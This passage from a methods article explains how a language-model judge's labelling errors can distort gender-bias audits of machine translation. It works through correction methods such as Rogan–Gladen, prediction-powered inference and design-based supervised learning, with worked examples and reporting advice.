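COMET's record can support using a language model as an evaluator without showing that the evaluator is fair. Jang and colleagues tested GEMBA-MQM, which prompts a language model to list a translation's errors. With GPT-4.1 mini, it agreed with human quality ratings better than any other method in their study, but it also leaned more toward masculine translations than CometKiwi 22 did in all six languages.

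Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues can reasonably reply that their judge has a narrower task than a metric, since it is prompted directly about gender. The judge also sees only one translation, *el doctor* or *la doctora*, and labels its gender rather than choosing between the two. The 28% error rate for women therefore doesn't measure how often Claude would misread *la doctora*.

Savoldi and colleagues' study of gender-neutral translation fits this argument. The quality metric xCOMET gave the Italian translations an average score of 0.95, although many of them weren't neutral when the source called for neutrality. The team needed GPT-4o's labels to find those failures.

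The reply is weaker for *l'architecte*, where the judge has no gender cue, just as a metric has none when the source is ambiguous. The metrics' error rates don't apply to this case either, but their tendency to favor masculine forms is a reason to check it.

An auditor could use GAMBIT+ to test the judge on clearly marked forms in more languages. Each text has a known occupation and a requested gender, so the auditor could give the judge both versions and count its errors for each gender and occupation.

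## How far can small labelling errors distort an audit, and can they be corrected?

An auditor who knows how often the judge mislabels each gender can use simple arithmetic to calculate how those errors change the audit's figures. A 2% error rate barely affects some results but makes others useless.

### From error rates to the measured share

Suppose a system translates 1,000 texts about electricians and makes 20 of the electricians women. The judge labels 98% of feminine forms and 98% of masculine forms correctly. On average, it finds 19.6 of the 20 women. It also labels 2% of the 980 men as women, which adds another 19.6. The audit therefore reports about 39 women, half of whom are mislabelled men.

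The general formula needs three numbers: the true share of feminine forms (*p*), the judge's recall for feminine forms (*Se*) and its recall for masculine forms (*Sp*). The share that the judge reports is

*q* = *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*)

In the example, *q* = 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0392, or 3.9%.

How much this matters depends on the reference the auditor uses. Suppose that 4% of real electricians are women:

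| | Correct labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Feminine share | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| Feminine GRAPE, labour statistics (4% women) | −0.50 | −0.02 |
| Feminine GRAPE, parity | −0.96 | −0.92 |

Small labelling errors can make a system that halves women's share look almost perfectly accurate when the reference is labour statistics, but they hardly change the score when the reference is parity. GRAPE divides by the reference share, so one percentage point of labelling error changes the score by 0.25 when the reference is 4% and by 0.02 when it is 50%.

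This judge is equally good at recognising men and women, yet it makes the system look fairer than it is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the direction of the error for any judge with two labels. The reported share is correct only when the true share *p* equals (1 − *Sp*) / (2 − *Se* − *Sp*). It is too high when *p* is below that value and too low when *p* is above it. When the two recalls are equal, that value is 50%, so the errors move every share towards an even split.

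A judge with a masculine stereotype would underestimate the share of women, but only slightly in this case. If it missed one woman in ten and never mislabelled a man, the measured share would be 1.8% instead of 2%. Mistakes about men matter more here because there are 49 times as many men as women. For nurses, whom most systems make feminine, mistakes about women would matter more.

### The French figures

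Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues' judge labelled 4% of Google Translate's gendered French translations as feminine. If the judge made errors in the audit at the same 1.7% rate as in the French test, and every error labelled a masculine form as feminine, errors would make up about two fifths of that 4%, and the true feminine share would be 2.3%. If every error went the other way, the true share would be 5.7%. The translations would be heavily masculine in either case.

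Mistakes could account for even more of the 4%, because a test's overall error rate doesn't carry over to texts with a different mix of genders. If half of the test texts were masculine and all 500 errors fell on them, the judge would be mislabelling 3.4% of masculine forms. In an audit where nearly every form is masculine, more than four fifths of the reported women would then be mislabelled masculine forms. This is an extreme assumption, but the published figures don't rule it out. If it were true, Google Translate would be more skewed than the audit reports.

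Translating more texts reduces chance variation but not labelling error. With 9,805 texts, chance variation in a share of 4% is about ±0.4 percentage points, already much smaller than a labelling error of 1.7 points. An ordinary confidence interval measures only chance variation, so it can be narrow and still be centred on the wrong number.

### Errors that differ between jobs

If the judge has the same error rates for two jobs, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by (*Se* + *Sp* − 1). When both recalls, *Se* and *Sp*, are 98%, a true gap of 10 percentage points becomes 9.6. Such errors shrink a gap but can't create one, and they can reverse one only if the judge does worse than chance.

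Differential error, where the error rate differs between groups, can do both. For example, a translation system might make 20% of plumbers and 20% of midwives feminine, and so show no stereotype. Two judges each label 1,000 translations per job, and both are right 95% of the time for each job. The first has 95% recall for both genders. The second makes only stereotyped mistakes, labelling 50 of the 200 female plumbers as men and 50 of the 800 male midwives as women.

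| | Plumbers, feminine share | Midwives, feminine share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct labels | 20% | 20% |
| Judge with even errors | 23% | 23% |
| Judge with stereotyped errors | 15% | 25% |

The second judge's errors create a stereotype that isn't in the data, and its accuracy doesn't reveal this. Even its overall feminine share is exactly right, because the two kinds of mistake cancel out. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) proves the general result for two groups of equal size. If a model scores one group too high by some amount and the other too low by the same amount, its average error is zero, but the measured difference between the groups is off by twice that amount.

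The same mechanism can hide a stereotype. If a system really made 15% of plumbers and 25% of midwives feminine, a judge with the opposite mistakes would report 20% for both. Such mistakes seem less likely with a language model, although one that overcorrects for stereotypes could make them.

### A false pattern in news comments

Differential error has already produced a false finding in a large dataset. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had language models label 1.25 million news comments as toxic or not, and compared the results with crowd workers' labels. Toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of depth in a reply thread according to the crowd workers' labels, but rises by 0.93 points per level according to Claude Haiku 5.5's.

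The distortion came mostly from the word "you". Haiku flagged as toxic 12% of the non-toxic comments that didn't contain it and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. People deep in a thread are usually answering somebody, so they say "you" more often, and Haiku makes more mistakes on their comments. When the researchers changed "you" to "they" throughout a sample of the comments, the distortion fell by two thirds.

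Haiku agreed poorly with the crowd, with a kappa of 0.25, but Yue and Vance prove that even high agreement does not guarantee an accurate trend. A judge with a kappa of 0.9 that flagged as many comments as the crowd did could still produce a trend anywhere from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. Those limits assume that the mistakes fall in the worst possible places. In practice, none of the labelling systems with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed a trend or made a non-significant one significant, though they missed some real ones.

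That is fairly good news for occupation audits, where a judge's agreement with people should usually be well above 0.6. But the danger is greatest when a judge's weakness coincides with what the auditor is studying, as when a gender judge relies on job stereotypes in an audit of job stereotypes.

Yue and Vance also test whether the judge flags comments more often at greater depth even among comments that people labelled non-toxic. Any increase must come from the judge. A gender auditor could run the same check on translations that people labelled masculine, comparing how often the judge labels plumbers and midwives feminine.

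### Labels that drop out

Unnecessary "not clear" answers also distort an audit if they mostly affect one gender. Suppose a system's output contains 900 male and 100 female plumbers, and the judge answers "not clear" for 40 of the women. Excluding those 40 lowers the measured female share from 10% to 6.3% (60 of 960).

Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, measured this effect for a related task, guessing race from names. They used about 20,000 North Carolina voters who had stated their race when they registered. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only half of the voters and got 89% of those right, partly because it skipped the hard names. A conventional name classifier got 94% right when it labelled only the half it was most confident about.

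The skipped names distorted the estimated age gap between White and Black voters. White voters in the sample were 4.3 years older on average, but the gap was 10.3 years using Haiku's labels. Skipped names accounted for 4.4 of the 6 extra years, because Haiku tended to answer "Unknown" for older Black voters. When the other classifier filled in the missing labels, the error in the age gap almost disappeared.

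Filling in missing labels didn't correct the wrong ones, though. The true White–Black gap in Democratic registration was 53 points. The estimate from Haiku's labels was 34 points, and filling in the missing labels made it slightly worse.

Pipal and colleagues found similar caution with gender. Haiku labelled only 8% of 10,000 Chinese given names, many of them ambiguous by design. It labelled just 10% of the mostly female names female, but was right 92% of the time when it used that label. A name is much weaker evidence than *la doctora*, so these figures don't predict how often a judge would skip a marked translation. They do show why an auditor needs to know which texts the judge skips, as well as how many.

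### A test for each combination

To detect differential error, a test set has to include both men and women in occupations stereotyped as male and in occupations stereotyped as female. It needs male and female plumbers, and male and female midwives, with enough texts in each of the four groups to estimate an error rate. Two more groups, plumbers and midwives whose gender the text doesn't show, would test the "not clear" label. The auditor should then report the counts of each label separately for every group.

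The best texts for measuring labelling errors are the audited systems' own translations, but few of the plumbers in them are women. If 2% of a system's plumbers are feminine, a random sample of 500 plumbers will contain about ten feminine ones. An auditor can get more by giving the same systems English sentences that call the plumber "she". Some translations will still be masculine, but that doesn't matter, because people label the gender shown in the translation.

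Two hundred texts per group would be enough to distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 10%, but not to reliably distinguish 2% from 4%. A difference that small can still matter when feminine forms are rare.

### Subtracting the expected errors

If the auditor knows the error rates, the formula for *q* can run backwards:

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

For the electricians, this gives (0.0392 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0192 / 0.96 = 0.02, the true 2%. Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen (1978), who devised it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* because the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how many have a disease. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the same correction for language models.

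However, the auditor never knows the error rates exactly. Suppose people check 200 masculine forms and find that the judge mislabelled 4. The estimated error rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 5%. At 0.8%, the corrected feminine share is 3.2%. At 5%, it is below zero, because errors alone would have produced more feminine labels than the judge reported. So the true share could be anywhere from 0% to 3.2%, even if every other number in the formula is exact. If the workforce is 4% women, the GRAPE score could be anywhere from −1 to −0.2.

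If people checked 2,000 masculine forms and found 40 errors, the error rate would be between about 1.5% and 2.7%, and the corrected share between 1.3% and 2.5%. This is precise enough to show that the system underrepresents women, but it takes ten times as many human labels.

The choice of which forms people check affects how uncertain the result is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a formula for the confidence interval and a method for dividing a fixed number of human labels between the two classes. For the electricians, their formula implies that people should check about 49 masculine forms for every feminine one. The ratio is this high, even in an audit concerned with women, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from men whom the judge might have labelled as women. A crossed test needs more even groups because it is meant to show whether the errors follow stereotypes.

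The correction also assumes that the error rates are right for the texts being labelled. In the plumber and midwife example, separate error rates for each job recover 20% for both. A single pair of rates used for both jobs can't remove the false gap, and may enlarge it. When Yue and Vance applied the standard correction to Haiku's false rise in toxicity, the correction increased the rise from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level, because the method treated it as a real trend that random errors had shrunk.

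Using one audited system's error rates to correct another's results is risky for the same reason. Suppose two translators both use a feminine form for 2% of electricians, but the judge mislabels 2% of masculine forms from the first and 3% from the second, whose grammar is worse. If the auditor uses the first system's error rates for both, the corrected shares are 2% and 3%, and the second translator appears to use feminine forms 50% more often than the first.

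*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly the correction can fail with a weak judge. The correction divides by *J* = *Se* + *Sp* − 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one, so a low *J* magnifies any mismatch in error rates. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, *J* was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. In one biology comparison that used shared error rates, the corrected result put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. A gender judge with 98% recall for both genders has a *J* of 0.96, so dividing by it magnifies a mismatch very little, but the electricians example shows that the mismatch still matters when one gender is rare.

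### Combining the judge with a random sample of human labels

Another approach avoids estimating separate error rates. People label a random sample of the audit's own translations, and the auditor uses the difference between their labels and the judge's to correct the total. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the general method, usually shortened to PPI. For a share, it is

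estimate = judge's share in the unchecked texts + (human share − judge's share in the checked texts)

Suppose the judge labels 10,000 translations and people check a random 500. In those 500, people label 2.2% as feminine and the judge labels 4.0% as feminine, so the judge's figure is 1.8 percentage points too high. The judge labels 3.9% of the other 9,500 as feminine. Subtracting 1.8 points from that gives a corrected estimate of 2.1%.

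The method gives valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about the judge's accuracy or biases, if the sample is random and large enough. It is therefore safer than Rogan–Gladen when the judge might rely on stereotypes. To compare plumbers with midwives, the auditor needs a random sample for each job.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen still works when the checked texts have a different mix of classes from the audit, as long as the judge's answer depends only on the true label. PPI can be biased in that case. With Rogan–Gladen, error rates from a test set that is half women can correct an audit that is 2% women, but only if the judge mislabels women plumbers as often as women midwives. An auditor who isn't sure of that should check a random sample of the audit's texts instead.

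Plain PPI can also be wasteful. *PPI++* (2023) points out that poor predictions can make its intervals wider than those from the human labels alone, and adds a weight, λ, to prevent this:

estimate = human share + λ × (judge's share in the unchecked texts − judge's share in the checked texts)

With λ = 0, the auditor ignores the judge, and with λ = 1 the formula is plain PPI. The method uses the data to choose the λ that makes the estimate as precise as possible.

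A judge with 98% recall for both genders sounds like one that deserves a weight near 1. For the electricians, though, the best λ is about 0.5, and plain PPI is no more precise than simply using the 500 human labels. The judge's mistakes are as common as the women it is trying to count. The benefit depends on the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones, ρ², which can be calculated from the recalls and the true share:

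| True feminine share | ρ² | 500 human labels plus the judge are worth |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2% | 0.48 | about 960 human labels |
| 20% | 0.88 | about 4,300 human labels |
| 50% | 0.92 | about 6,400 human labels |

The last column assumes that the judge has labelled enough texts to make chance variation in its own share negligible. The judge has the same recalls in every row, but it saves far more human work when the genders are fairly balanced. Based on simulations, Arawjo (2026) suggests in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and is too poor to use below 0.2. A 98% accurate judge only just meets the 0.4 threshold for the electricians.

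### Checking some texts more often than others

A random sample spends most of its effort on masculine forms that the judge got right. Design-based supervised learning, or DSL, lets the auditor check some texts more often than others. Egami and colleagues introduced it in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023). Each text must have a known chance of being checked, and that chance can't be zero. If feminine counts as 1 and masculine as 0, a simplified version replaces the judge's label for each checked text with

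judge's label + (human label − judge's label) / chance of checking

Unchecked texts keep the judge's label. Suppose women are coded as 1 and men as 0, and people check one text in 20. If they find a man whom the judge labelled as a woman, his corrected value is 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.05 = −19. This cancels out the 19 similar mistakes that, on average, go unchecked for each one found. The auditor can then use the corrected values in an ordinary analysis, such as a regression of gender on how stereotypically male each job is.

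For the electricians, the auditor could have people check half of the feminine labels and one in 40 of the masculine ones. With 10,000 translations, that is about 196 feminine and 240 masculine labels. The checkers would find that roughly half of the feminine labels are wrong, and correcting for this would remove most of the error with fewer than 500 human labels. They would probably find no women among the 240 masculine labels, but women could still make up about 1% of all the masculine labels.

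Yue and Vance extend this by using the judge's scores to decide which texts people should label. In simulated audits with 1,000 to 8,000 human labels, their method's confidence intervals were about three quarters as wide as DSL's. In some cases, PPI++, which samples every text with equal probability, gave intervals that contained the true value only 55% of the time instead of 95%. This happened with patterns that depended heavily on a few comments, which a small random sample usually missed. An occupation audit could have the same problem with small groups such as women plumbers.

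All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. If the annotators assume that *l'architecte* is a man, the correction will move the judge's results towards their mistake.

### How often labelling errors change a conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how often researchers would reach a different conclusion using a language model's labels instead of human ones. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, had 18 models produce 13 million labels, and tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

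The best models had an error risk of about 31%. This is the average of two error rates, not the share of all hypotheses that came out wrong. When human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26% of the time. When human labels did show a significant difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time.

Higher accuracy helped, but less than one might expect. On one task, some labels had an F-score of 93% and still carried a 50% risk. Errors were most common when a result was close to the usual significance threshold. Some of those disagreements are probably harmless, since two good sets of labels can easily give results on different sides of a threshold. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and many of the tasks, such as judging political ideology, are much harder than identifying gender from *la doctora*.

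The translation audit's masculine share of 96% is so high that small labelling errors are unlikely to change the conclusion. The finding that systems follow stereotypes slightly more closely than employment is less certain, because it rests on small differences between correlations, which a modest amount of stereotyped labelling could produce.

Baumann and colleagues also tested remedies, and found that combining human and model labels worked less well than the theory suggests. Using 100 human labels alone gave false positives about 10% of the time, and adding uncorrected model labels raised that to at least 30%. DSL and a similar method brought false positives back down, but missed many more real differences than the uncorrected labels did. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%.

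The calculation for the electricians probably explains this. A correction helps little when the judge's labels correlate weakly with human ones, as they probably did in many of these tasks. Correction should help more in an audit of clearly marked gender, except in jobs where one gender hardly appears.

Uncorrected labels can mislead an audit even when they agree closely with people's labels. Arawjo found that, for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, false positives peaked when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge has little random noise, so even a tiny systematic bias shows up as a significant difference. For yes-or-no labels, the risk of false positives fell as agreement rose but didn't disappear.

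Researchers can also change their result, deliberately or accidentally, by choosing a different judge. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes choosing a model as choosing an error profile. Baumann and colleagues found that, for 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered this to 70%. An auditor who tries several judges and reports only one could therefore easily find a stereotype that human labels would not show.

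### What to report

Researchers can prevent that kind of selection by registering the judge, the prompt and the planned comparisons before the audit. Baumann and colleagues also recommend listing every model and prompt tried and publishing the human and model labels. Fiedler adds that before correcting anything, researchers should report the judge's quality separately for each system they compare, with confidence intervals.

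An occupation audit would benefit most from adding a table that compares the judge's labels with human labels for each combination of gender and job type, including "not clear". Readers could then use the counts to redo the correction. The auditor should report the raw share next to the corrected one, and the confidence interval should include uncertainty in both the error rates and the translations. The auditor should also explain how the texts for human checking were chosen, since PPI and DSL depend on that choice.

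These error rates apply only to the model version the auditor tested. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that companies may change a hosted model without notice and withdraw older versions. An auditor who repeats the audit a year later should have people check a new sample, even if the prompt and the model's name are the same. A downloaded open model avoids this problem because its files don't change.
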